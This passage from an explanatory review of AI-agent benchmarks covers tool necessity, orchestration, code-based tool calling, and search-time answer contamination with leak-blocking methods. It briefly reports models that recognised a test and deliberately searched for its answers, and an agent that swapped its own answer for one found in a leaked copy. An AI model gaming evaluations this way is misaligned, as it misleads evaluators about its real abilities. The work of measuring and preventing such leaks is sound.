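Ma and colleagues compared this agent with DeepResearcher on seven sets of questions, giving both the same tools. A language model graded the answers. The Proof-of-Use agent scored higher on every set, by 4.2 to 10.6 points. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its score less. On a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the score of DeepResearcher with its original tools fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

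These results show that the new reward produces a better search agent, but not how far it prevents empty calls. The reward tests the agent's verdict on a passage, not whether its answer depends on that passage, so an agent could learn to recognise helpful passages but still answer from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree. The inserted passages also don't have to be true, so training on them might make an agent more willing to believe plausible but false results. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only retrieval tools, so their results don't show whether the method works for code interpreters.

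### Tasks that fail without the result

On some tasks, taking away a tool's results ruins the agent's performance. *SimuVerity* tests whether agents can use the simulation program Simulink to model engineered systems, such as an electric axle or a ventilator, from a written specification. The grader simulates each model under conditions the agent hasn't seen and scores it out of 100. A model that doesn't run or lacks essential parts scores zero.

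In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose ten tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 had done well, one from each field of engineering. With all its tools, the agent had averaged 78.46 over three runs. They then blocked it from running simulations but still let it build, inspect and compile models. Its average fell to 7.88. All ten scores dropped, eight of them to zero.

Some of the high scores used to choose the tasks were probably lucky, and Zhang and colleagues reused the original runs for comparison. This exaggerates the drop a little, but luck can't explain a drop of 70 points. The effect on the whole benchmark must be smaller, since the agent averaged only 42.86 on all 101 tasks and couldn't lose more than that.

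The missing simulation results may not explain the whole drop either. The agent delivered no model in almost half of the restricted runs, although it didn't need a simulation to save a file. It may have reacted badly when the software rejected its calls.

Still, the contrast with the image agents makes sense. The agent that had to identify the glove's material could see the photo before it wrote any code, but an agent that designs a control system can't be sure how the system will behave until it runs a simulation. The simulation gives the agent new information, which it can use to find and fix its mistakes.

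The agent needed the feedback more than it needed a particular set of tools. In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed all its special Simulink tools but let it run scripts from the command line. Its average score was only 18.23, but it scored slightly higher on the battery and fluid tasks than with the full set of tools.

The effect of a tool is even simpler to see when a question depends on a file. One GAIA question comes with a spreadsheet in which each cell represents a plot of land and its colour shows who owns it or whether it is eligible. The agent has to decide whether a route can pass through every eligible plot once and return to its start. Żywot and colleagues gave this question to the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Without tools, it replied that it couldn't answer without the data. With tools, it read the colours from the file, ran code to check for a route, and correctly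 answered "no".

A model needs a file tool to work out the answer to this question, but it can guess "yes" or "no" without one and be right half the time. If the question asked for the number of eligible plots, the answer would be much harder to guess.

On the 165 GAIA questions with published answers, removing only the file reader lowered the agent's score from 23.0% to 16.4%. The effect is limited because only some of the questions have files. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the agent solved 36 without a code interpreter and 33 with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

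### What makes a result indispensable

A tool result is necessary when it contains something the model can neither remember nor work out. Examples include the contents of a new file, the behaviour of a machine the agent has just designed, and the invented data and recent facts that some benchmarks already use.

A weak model may need a code interpreter for a long sum that a strong model can do without one, so a benchmark built around such sums can stop testing tool use as models improve. The same can happen with image details that a better model can see without zooming in.

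The answer also has to depend on the result in a way that makes it hard to guess. The spreadsheet of land plots has information the model needs, but the question is yes-or-no, so a guess has about a 50% chance of being right. A benchmark designer can check both conditions by removing or corrupting the result and seeing whether the score drops sharply. However, the LiveBrowseComp test with missing documents showed that agents may then abandon answers they know.

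A task can require a tool's result without testing planning. Reading one number from a private file, for example, requires a tool but almost no orchestration. In another of Żywot and colleagues' examples, which requires more, the agent gets a spreadsheet listing the revenue and rent of vendors in a shopping mall and has to name the business type of the vendor with the lowest ratio of revenue to rent. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, it read the file correctly but gave no answer. When it first planned to divide revenue by rent for each vendor, find the minimum and look up that vendor's type, it read the same file and correctly answered "Finance".

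## Can one tool do the work of several?

An agent may depend on its tool results and still need only one of the tools the designer expected it to combine. The museum question calls for searching, reading pages and calculating. If the code interpreter has internet access, a single program might download the reports, extract the figures and compute the growth rates.

One tool can do the work of several in two ways. It may make another tool unnecessary, as when an agent edits a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python instead of opening the spreadsheet program. It may also run a script that calls the other tools, so that the model makes one request instead of fifty.

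### How many tasks need both tools?

Suppose researchers test an agent four times: with tools A and B, with A alone, with B alone, and with neither. Call the four accuracies F, A, B and N. A task needs both tools, for this agent, if the agent solves it with both but not with either one alone. The four scores don't give the exact share of such tasks, but they do set limits on it:

max(0, F − A − B + N) ≤ share that needs both ≤ F − max(A, B)

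This assumes that adding a tool never makes the agent fail a task it could already solve, so the agent with both tools solves every task it solves with A alone or B alone. Subtracting these tasks from F leaves the ones that need both tools. The share to subtract is at least the larger of A and B, which gives the upper limit. It is at most A + B − N, because the tasks the agent solves with no tools are included in both A and B and should count only once. This gives the lower limit.

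If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with both search and code, 45 with search alone, 30 with code alone and 20 with neither, then one tool or none is enough for 45 to 55 of the tasks. The other 5 to 15 tasks it solves need both.

*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the four scores that this calculation needs but doesn't do the calculation. The benchmark has 209 questions about photos, screenshots and diagrams. One question has a photo of several beers and asks which German brand has the most alcohol per can. Gemini 3 Pro enlarged parts of the photo to read the labels, then searched the web for the strength of each beer.

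The designers wanted every task to require at least two kinds of tool. They ran a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on each candidate task to check that the task required a mix of tools, and dropped tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without any tools.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.27% with all the tools, 26.32% with search tools only, 20.10% with image-processing tools only and 18.18% with no tools. So at most 2 of the 209 tasks (0.95%) needed both search and image processing. The table shows the calculation for both models tested, in numbers of tasks.

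| Model | All tools | Search only | Image processing only | No tools | Needed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 55 | 42 | 38 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 28 | 36 | 28 | 1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the benchmark rewards combining the two kinds of tool, because both models scored highest when they had all the tools. But the full set added only two tasks to Gemini's total and one to Claude's.

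Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash solved 21.05% of the tasks in a single run but 51.67% at least once in 16 runs, so the tasks it solves vary a lot from run to run. Randomly chosen runs scored between 17.09% and 21.05%, a spread of about eight tasks.

This variation can break the assumption behind the limits, because an agent may solve a task with search alone and then fail it with all the tools, by bad luck or because an extra tool misleads it. Each such task raises the upper limit by one. If Gemini failed ten tasks this way, as many as twelve could have needed both kinds of tool. The published totals don't show how many it failed this way, but results for each task, averaged over several runs, would.

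The limits also don't cover unsolved tasks. Gemini failed 152 of the 209 tasks even with every tool, and those may be the ones that need both search and image processing. Gemini earned almost none of its points by combining the two, but a better agent might earn many that way.

The limits also don't rule out other planning across tools. The search-only agent could still search for text, search for images and open pages, and many tasks may have needed all three.

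The same calculation gives a very different result for WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks for agents that use both a graphical desktop and a command line. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included a task only if they judged that it needed both. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks with both interfaces, 1.8% with the desktop alone and 3.5% with the command line alone. An agent with neither interface can't do anything, so between 29.8% and 31.6% of the tasks needed both, which is nearly all of the tasks Claude passed.

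Part of that need comes from technical limits and the benchmark's rules. Agents that had only the desktop filled their context windows with screenshots before they could finish. The grader also gives zero to an agent that bypasses a graphical program the task requires, even if a script could produce the same file.

### Desktop tasks without the desktop

OSWorld, a popular test of computer use, has 361 tasks on a Linux machine, such as editing a presentation or exporting a table. About a third of them involve more than one application. The grader checks only whether the machine ends up in the right state, not which applications the agent used.

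The research group Epoch AI went through every task to see how much of this work needs a graphical interface. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. In a further 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the pointing and clicking.

In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can do it with a short script once it has found out which file is open. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its scaffold included no code tool.

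Epoch AI's percentages are judgements about what is possible. One reviewer sorted all the tasks, and a second checked a random sample. Li and colleagues tested the idea by limiting GPT-5.5 to commands and code, with no view of the screen, on most of OSWorld's tasks. It passed 79.1%, compared with 77.3% for the same model using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It also needed about half as many steps, 14.3 per task instead of 29.0.

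The command-line agent passed 79.2% of the tasks that involve several applications, and the screen-based agent passed 83.7%. So one general tool was enough for most of the tasks that seem to require moving between programs.

These pass rates are far above the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI thought could avoid much of the graphical interface. One likely reason is that the command-line agent could control the web browser through code. Li and colleagues also replaced OSWorld's grader with a language model, whose verdicts they checked by hand. The new grader accepts any genuine way of achieving the user's goal, so their figures aren't comparable with ordinary OSWorld scores.

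*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents for office work, also found that a command line was the best choice. Agents with only a command line performed better and cost less than agents that wrote scripts to call a fixed catalogue of tools.

One tool can replace another only if it can reach everything the task involves. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted command-line agents to a set of ready-made commands for each of 18 programs and told them not to edit files directly. The best of these agents passed 48.2% of the 440 desktop tasks, while the best screen-based agent passed 59.1%.

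When Zhou and colleagues added missing commands, the command-line score rose to 69.3%. They chose them based on what the grader checks, so this score shows what better commands could make possible, not how the agent would do on new tasks. But it suggests that much of the original deficit came from gaps in the commands.

### The same tasks with and without code

The OSWorld agents could use scripts to avoid other tools. In E-Bench, a script can only call the tools the agent already has, so the benchmark isolates the effect of making those calls from a program.

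Zheng and colleagues built E-Bench at the Chinese company Tencent. It simulates three of the company's products: the game Honor of Kings, the music service QQ Music and the conferencing service Tencent Meeting. Each simulation has a database of invented records and 25 to 33 tools for reading and changing them. In one of the 323 tasks, a user wants to add every song they have played at least five times to their favourites, unless it is already there. There are 38 such songs, and the tool for adding favourites takes one song at a time.

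To create a task, Claude Opus 4.7 explores a copy of the database, changes some records, and writes a request that a user might make to get the same result. The request identifies songs by a rule, such as "played at least five times", instead of listing them. The task writer can query the whole database directly, but the agent under test can see only what the product's tools return. Because of this difference, which Zheng and colleagues call the information gap, the agent has to find the right songs before it can add them.

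The task writer can also run programs that call the tools many times and process the results. The agent in the basic version can't run code, so it has to request every tool call itself and do the counting and comparing in its own reasoning.

Three models then attempted each task using the task writer's tools, and a task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them reproduced the recorded changes. Zheng and colleagues also removed tasks that a weak model solved easily.

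The grader compares the agent's changes to the database with the recorded changes. A task changes about 25 rows on average and as many as 221, and one wrong or extra change fails the task. In one run, the agent had to mark a friend as a favourite in Honor of Kings. It misread a field and entered that the friend had marked the user. It later added the correct entry but did not remove the wrong one, so it failed.

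E-Bench-Code is the same test with one more tool, which runs Python programs that can call the product's tools. The agent still can't query the database directly, so the information gap remains. But once it has found the 38 songs, it can add them all with a short loop.

All eleven models in the main comparison did better with code. Their average accuracy over three runs rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. The table shows four of them, with the share of tasks on which each used code in all three runs.

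| Model | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Gain in points | Tasks on which it always used code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 3.8 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 99 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 3.1 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6 | 62.5 | 19.9 | 100 |

Zheng and colleagues also give a lower score of 59.1% for Gemini with code, which would reduce its gain to 16.5 points.

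Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models that rose in the ranking use code most effectively. How often a model uses code doesn't explain its gain, since these four models nearly always used it but gained very different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro skipped code on a sizeable share of the tasks and still gained 13.2 points.

The average number of tool calls that a model requested fell from 60.42 to 15.86 per task. This figure excludes calls made from inside a script, so the agents may have used the product's tools about as often as before. But the average number of turns also fell, from 14.87 to 9.87, and the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 fell from $3.40 to $0.83 per task.

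When models had the choice, they tended to use code mainly for tasks that needed many calls. Tasks on which a model never used code were fairly easy, and its results on them were almost the same in both versions of the test. On tasks where it used code in only some runs, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.7%. The gains were largest on tasks where it always used code.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps more with computation than with reasoning. They labelled each task with the abilities it needs, and the gain from code ranged from 10.6 points for filtering records by several conditions to 7.6 points for judging exact limits, such as whether a room is free. The evidence is weak because the range is only three points and a typical task has two or three labels. Tasks in which later calls depend on earlier results gained 8.7 points, nearly as much as the average task.

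The models failed 45.4% of their attempts without code and 36.1% with it, so code prevented only about a fifth of the failures. Most failures evidently had some cause other than having to make calls one at a time.

Even with code, no model was reliable enough to solve more than 69% of the tasks in all three runs. Most of the reliability figures match fractions of 284 tasks, not 323, so they may leave some tasks out.

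E-Bench probably favours code more than most benchmarks do. The task writer and the models that checked the tasks could all use programs, so tasks that suit a program were more likely to be kept. Tencent also tested its own model, Hy3, which came seventh without code and fifth with it. The company hasn't released the tasks because it doesn't want developers to train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks.

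### What a script can and can't decide

*ProgAgent* (2026) calls this approach programmatic tool calling. The model writes a program that calls tools, processes their results and handles errors. The results stay in the program's variables, and the model sees only what the program prints.

A script can make any decision that the model can write as a rule before the results come back. For each song, it can check whether it has at least five plays and whether it is already a favourite. It can look up a colleague, pass their identifier to the calendar tool, and pick the first hour when everyone is free. It can also retry a failed call, or switch to another tool if the first returns nothing.

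A script can't interpret a result that the model didn't anticipate. In the marathon question, a script can search for the men's record, but it then has to find the name of the race in ordinary prose, and the model would have to guess the page's wording in advance. The script could call a language model to read the page, but that model would then be making the decision.

The usual solution is to write the program in stages. The model prints the search result, reads that the race was in London, and writes the next piece of code.

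*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of calling tools on 240 simulated tasks, such as finding the cheapest way to buy groceries from several shops. GPT-5.4 solved 18.6% of the tasks with ordinary tool calls, 71.5% with scripts that could not reuse variables from earlier scripts, and 80.0% when it could write code in stages and keep its variables.

Mao and colleagues explain that a model writing a complete script has to assume how the tools behave and what format their results will have. If an assumption is wrong, the model may have to start over. When it works in stages, it can look at a result and correct its code without losing the data it has collected.

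The extra 8.5 points may not all come from working in stages, because the agent in that version also received notes about mistakes earlier agents had made with the same tools. Not every model benefited from the stages, as Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.9% with the staged version and 84.2% with separate scripts, compared with 61.8% with ordinary calls.

Scripts are least suited to tasks that change while the agent is working. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld, includes ten tasks of this kind. In one, the agent is filling in an expense claim when an email changes what it should claim. A script could check the inbox every minute, but its author couldn't write a rule for every message that might arrive.

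GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort in this benchmark on code, file operations and direct requests to other software. It did worse on tasks whose requirements appeared only on screen as the work went on. XLANG Lab analysed one run per model and warns against treating such patterns as cause and effect.

### Does a script count as orchestration?

One view is that a script bypasses the ability the benchmark is meant to test. In the basic version of E-Bench, an agent makes about 60 calls per task and has to keep track of what it has found and what it still has to do. With code, a loop does the tracking, so an agent that would lose its place after 20 songs can still add all 38.

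The other view is that a script is orchestration written in advance. To write the loop, the model has to realise that it needs the full listening history and the full list of current favourites, and that it must compare them before adding any songs. It has divided the task, chosen and ordered the tools, and arranged for results to pass between them. A programmer who wrote the same script would get credit for the plan, even though a computer carried it out.

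The second view is more convincing for tasks like these. Keeping count over 38 identical calls takes care but hardly any planning, and a loop does it better. A finished script can't show whether the model would notice a surprising result and change its plan. An agent that works in stages can do so between scripts, so its trajectory may provide that evidence too.

A script is evidence of orchestration only if its later calls use the results of earlier ones. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested scripts on questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, including 52 that require chains of up to 20 calls. The functions only returned the arguments they received, so the models worked out each intermediate value from their own knowledge and wrote it into the next call.

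Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.2% of these chains right with scripts and 80.8% with ordinary calls. The scripts made the right calls in the right order, but passed no results from one call to another. Patel and colleagues set out to compare two ways of writing calls, and their test is suitable for that. As a test of orchestration, though, it would give full marks to a chain in which no call uses an earlier call's result.

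Evaluators can tell the difference if they record both the calls made inside a script and the model's direct calls. In the song task, this record would show whether the 38 identifiers came from the listening history. A count of the direct calls alone would show only that the model ran some code.

Scores earned without code are still useful to some people. *Is Bash All You Need?* notes that security or compliance rules may restrict an agent to an approved list of actions. A company that also forbids scripts needs to know whether an agent can keep track of 60 separate calls. If a company allows scripts, E-Bench-Code is closer to how the agent would work in practice.

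## How often do agents find the benchmark's answers on the web?

An agent with a search tool may not have to plan if the benchmark's answers are online. Suppose someone had posted the marathon question with its answer, 13.5%. An agent that found the post could answer after one search, without looking up either winner's time or calculating anything.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns material from the test itself that gives clues to an answer. It can help even a model that never saw the question in training. Unlike an answer from memory, it usually leaves a trace in the agent's logs.

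How much it raises a score depends on how many questions leak and how much each leak helps:

inflation = r × (L − C)

Here r is the share of questions on which the agent finds a leak, L is its accuracy on those questions, and C is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. An agent that finds leaks on 10% of the questions, and gets 90% of those right instead of 60%, gains 3 points. An evaluator can work out r and L from the logs. To find C, the evaluator has to rerun those questions with the leaks blocked, or estimate it from other questions.

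### Matching web addresses

Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They flagged a question if the agent had retrieved any page whose address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models and datasets, restricts access to the official copies of HLE and GPQA, but users had uploaded open copies.

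The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1.9% to 4.2% of the GPQA questions and about 1% of the SimpleQA questions. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different one in an open copy, and gave that answer instead.

Han and colleagues then reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Both runs used the same questions, so the drop can't be because the leaked ones were easier. If the 15% means percentage points, the leaks added only about half a point to the overall HLE score.

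The address check would flag a Hugging Face dataset about athletes as a copy of HLE, because "athlete" contains the letters "hle", and it misses copies on sites other than Hugging Face. The rates apply only to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. Han and colleagues also tried agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

### Three grades of leak

A URL alone doesn't show that the page contained the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides leaks into three grades by how much the agent has found.

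| Grade | What the agent finds | How Wang and colleagues detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a benchmark, dataset or exam site | They match the address against a list of keywords |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer | They measure the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, relative to the question's length |
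| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the page with the question and the correct answer |

The metadata check is very broad. It matches all of GitHub and keywords such as "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could count as a leak.

The explicit-answer check is much stricter. The page must contain long passages of the question word for word, along with the right answer. A similar exam question about a patient of a different age doesn't count, and neither does a medical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer.

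Wang and colleagues compared only this last check with human judgement. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real. On part of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for the same exam, all of the leaks it reported were real. It also found 83.3% of the leaks people had found there, though that figure is based on at most 12 leaks.

### Leaks on six medical benchmarks

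Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and biological questions, most of them multiple choice. They chose medicine partly because exam questions are widely copied across revision sites and forums. The table shows how often the agent found each kind of leak and how accurate its answers were. The shares, and the accuracy when the agent found an explicit answer, are calculated from the paper's published counts.

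| Benchmark | Questions | Any metadata leak (%) | Explicit answer (%) | Accuracy with explicit answer (%) | Accuracy on the whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 24.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 29.8 | 7.7 | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 3.0 | 88.9 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 97.1 | 91.3 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 100 | 24.8 |
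| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 73.9 | 40.6 |

The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, but to fewer than 8% of the questions in every other set. MedXpertQA and HLE-149, both from 2025, had the lowest rates.

Wang and colleagues write that once the agent has found an answer, its accuracy exceeds 95% regardless of how hard the questions are. That is true of three of the six sets and nearly true of MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA, the agent got 6 of 23 questions wrong even after finding the answers, possibly because websites sometimes list the options in a different order, so the letter of the correct option may not match the benchmark's.

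They also report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.83% on the whole set and 20.78% on the questions without a metadata leak. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with which questions fell into each group.

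MedMCQA gives a better estimate because hundreds of its questions leaked. The agent answered about 85% of the other MedMCQA questions correctly. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without seeing their answers, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score. If it would have scored only 72.5% on them, its accuracy on the whole set without search, the leaks added about 5.4 points. Search raised the agent's score by 14.9 points, so on either assumption most of the gain came from something other than explicit answers.

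### Leaked questions may not be typical

Both estimates take C from other questions. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Agents tend to search longer on hard questions, which gives them more chances to come across a leak. Leaked questions would then be harder than average, and the comparison would understate the inflation. But the most often copied questions may be standard ones that the model already knows, in which case the comparison would overstate the inflation.

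The metadata results suggest that difficulty varies between the groups. On MedQA, the agent scored 88.0% on questions with a metadata leak and 92.8% on the rest, and MedMCQA shows a similar gap. The agent probably searched longer on hard questions and so came across more exam-site addresses, since seeing an address is unlikely to make it that much worse. On the other four sets, the agent scored higher on the questions with metadata leaks.

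Comparing the agent's answers before and after a leak avoids the problem, because the question stays the same. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer in 19.3% of cases at the step where it found an explicit answer, and in 79.5% one step later. But Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the agent hadn't yet stated an answer, which exaggerates the increase.

They also fitted a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients take to recover. Here it estimates how finding a leak changes the rate, per step, at which the agent reaches its first correct answer. Explicit answers multiplied that rate by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the set. Metadata leaks were mostly associated with a lower rate, which again suggests that they are a sign of long searches on hard questions.

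Leaks can be very common and still add little to a score. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 questions of MedQA, and on 60 of them it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. In the formula, r was 60%, but C was already so close to L that there was almost nothing to gain.

Its passes on those questions are still poor evidence that Gemini can research a medical question, because it hardly needed to search.

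### Running the same questions with the leaks blocked

The most reliable way to find C is to repeat Han and colleagues' experiment on a benchmark that requires search. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) did this with five open agents on BrowseComp. They counted a run as leaked only if the agent sought out a benchmark-related page and a language model judged that the retrieved content closely matched the question. Then they blocked known copies of the benchmark, restricted the agents' access to local files, and measured accuracy again.

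| Agent | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking (%) | Overall drop in points | Runs with a leak (%) | Accuracy on leaked questions, before and after blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 63.4 → 58.3 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 91.6 → 46.5 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6 → 65.9 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 89.1 → 62.2 |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2 → 69.6 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 86.9 → 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3 → 70.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 77.8 → 51.9 |
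| Apodex-mini | 64.2 → 64.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 81.0 → 76.2 |

Without the leaks, the agents still solved between 46.5% and 76.2% of the leaked questions, so marking all of these questions wrong would underestimate the agents.

The inflation differed a lot between agents. Blocking left the order of these five unchanged, but it widened Apodex-mini's lead over Agents-A1 from 0.8 points to 5.8. Pang and colleagues have a stake in this result, because their own agent, at 61.6%, was behind Agents-A1 before blocking and ahead of it afterwards. The blocks may also have removed pages that the agents could have used legitimately, which would exaggerate the drops.

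In some of these runs, as in the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a model recognised the test and deliberately searched for its answers.

Corrections to published scores have been smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two changes to the model's BrowseComp results, made after Anthropic improved its method for detecting leaks. In the single-agent run, Anthropic found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

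The other score is for a system in which a lead agent delegates the research to several others. Here Anthropic found 11 such questions, blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. The system still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

Even the three lost questions may not all have depended on leaks. An agent that solves about 87% of questions would, on average, fail one or two of any 11 on a second attempt by chance.

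The corrections were somewhat larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), nine extra cases lowered the model's single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and its multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

These corrections cover only the leaks that Anthropic's earlier safeguards missed, so they don't show how many would occur without safeguards. Together with Pang and colleagues' results, they suggest that online answers typically add less than a point to a BrowseComp score, but can add several points for some agents on an unprotected web. Memory could be a much larger shortcut, since GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching in Pang and colleagues' test.

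### Blocking pages

A blocklist lets the agent use the live web but stops it from opening certain pages. For HLE, Anthropic blocks any URL that contains an entry on its list. The list covers whole sites, such as Hugging Face and some homework-help services, and individual papers and posts. A Claude model then reads every transcript for signs of a leak. People check the cases it flags, and confirmed leaks count as wrong answers.

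No blocklist is complete, because anyone can post a new copy of the answers. Anthropic later improved its check and found three more leaks on HLE, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Longer blocklists also make the test less realistic. Pang and colleagues block GitHub repositories and dataset pages, which a person researching a technical question would often want to read.

Some evaluators instead hide everything published after the benchmark. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to earlier pages, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary search. The later pages may have included legitimate sources as well as leaks.

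Date filters also let later material through. Han and colleagues note that Perplexity's filter relies on date information that some pages lack. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such filters aren't enough for tests that ask a model to "forecast" past events. It recommends stronger safeguards or saved, time-stamped copies of the web.

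*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, tested a model on predicting the outcomes of 150 already settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. With a saved copy of the web from before each outcome, the model did about as well as the market had at the time. With only a date filter, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, presumably because some search results revealed the outcome.

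In an audit of the saved copy, 4 of 600 search sessions returned something that was too new or impossible to date. The copy's search engine also slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent later, about as much as live search does.

### Freezing the web

A frozen collection goes further and replaces the web with a fixed set of documents, so every agent searches the same material and nobody can add a leaked answer later. *BrowseComp-Plus* built such a collection by giving OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and having it look for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones.

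About a third of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions were excluded, mostly because the model or the students couldn't find enough evidence or the software couldn't save a page. The remaining questions may therefore be easier to research than the original set.

The search is also easier in some ways, because the collection has about 120 documents per question and the designers gathered them for these questions. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) argues that having to search millions of pages makes the difficulty much more realistic, and proposes a version with tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. That version is larger but leaves out every other kind of website.

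Agents tested on frozen pages also don't have to deal with a changing web. *WebRetriever* (2026) notes that offline tests can't easily capture how agents explore and how well they cope with such changes. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared matched runs on the live web and on saved pages, and found that results depended substantially on which evidence the agent could reach and in what form. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the web changing.

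*LiveWeb-IE* (2026) measures the gap for a simpler task, extracting a value from a web page. It compared pages saved in the early 2010s with their November 2025 versions, using only pages where the correct value had not changed. With GPT-4o, accuracy (F1 score) fell by an average of 15.1% for methods that read the page's code and by 8.2% for the paper's own method. The pages had changed over more than a decade, and the systems didn't have to search for them, so the gap for search agents could be quite different.

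A closed collection can still leak answers if it contains the material used to make the test. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that searches curated sources, visited no leaked pages on 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, Wang and colleagues found leaks on 65 of 100 questions, although they also give the rate as 78%. A good researcher would look for the right abstract too, so whether finding it counts as contamination depends on whether the test is meant to measure research or reasoning.

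### Keeping the questions private

Designers can also let agents use the whole web and withhold the questions or answers, as GAIA does with most of its answers. This keeps the search realistic, but outsiders can't check the withheld part for mistakes.

Restricted downloads offer much less protection, because one person with access can publish a copy. Many designers also add a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps developers keep the test out of their training data. Han and colleagues found that some people had removed the marker from the copies they posted.

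Researchers can also leak private questions if they publish the search logs from an agent's test. A designer who takes questions from an existing exam can't make them private, because the answers may already be on a revision site.

For a live-web benchmark, the best compromise is probably to use a blocklist, check the logs, and rerun any leaked questions. This keeps most of the web open, and the agent has to repeat only a small share of the test.

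## What can pass the scoring without the task being done?

An agent can pass by submitting a correct answer it found leaked online. Some graders also pass agents that submit a wrong answer or nothing. Zhu and colleagues, who distinguish task validity from outcome validity, searched well-known benchmarks for such faults and used their findings to create the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

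Zhu and colleagues collected 78 benchmarks that either had been used by eight leading AI companies to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025 or had won academic awards. Most were simple sets of questions or short programming exercises, so the study concentrates on 17 that require an agent to work in several steps. These include GAIA, τ-bench, OSWorld and WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites.

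The checklist draws on good practice in these benchmarks, faults other researchers had reported, methods from fields such as software testing, and the team's experience of building benchmarks. It has 43 yes-or-no items in three parts.

Ten items concern task validity, including whether the evaluator clears leftover data between tasks, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether a reference program can solve every task, which would prove that they are all solvable.

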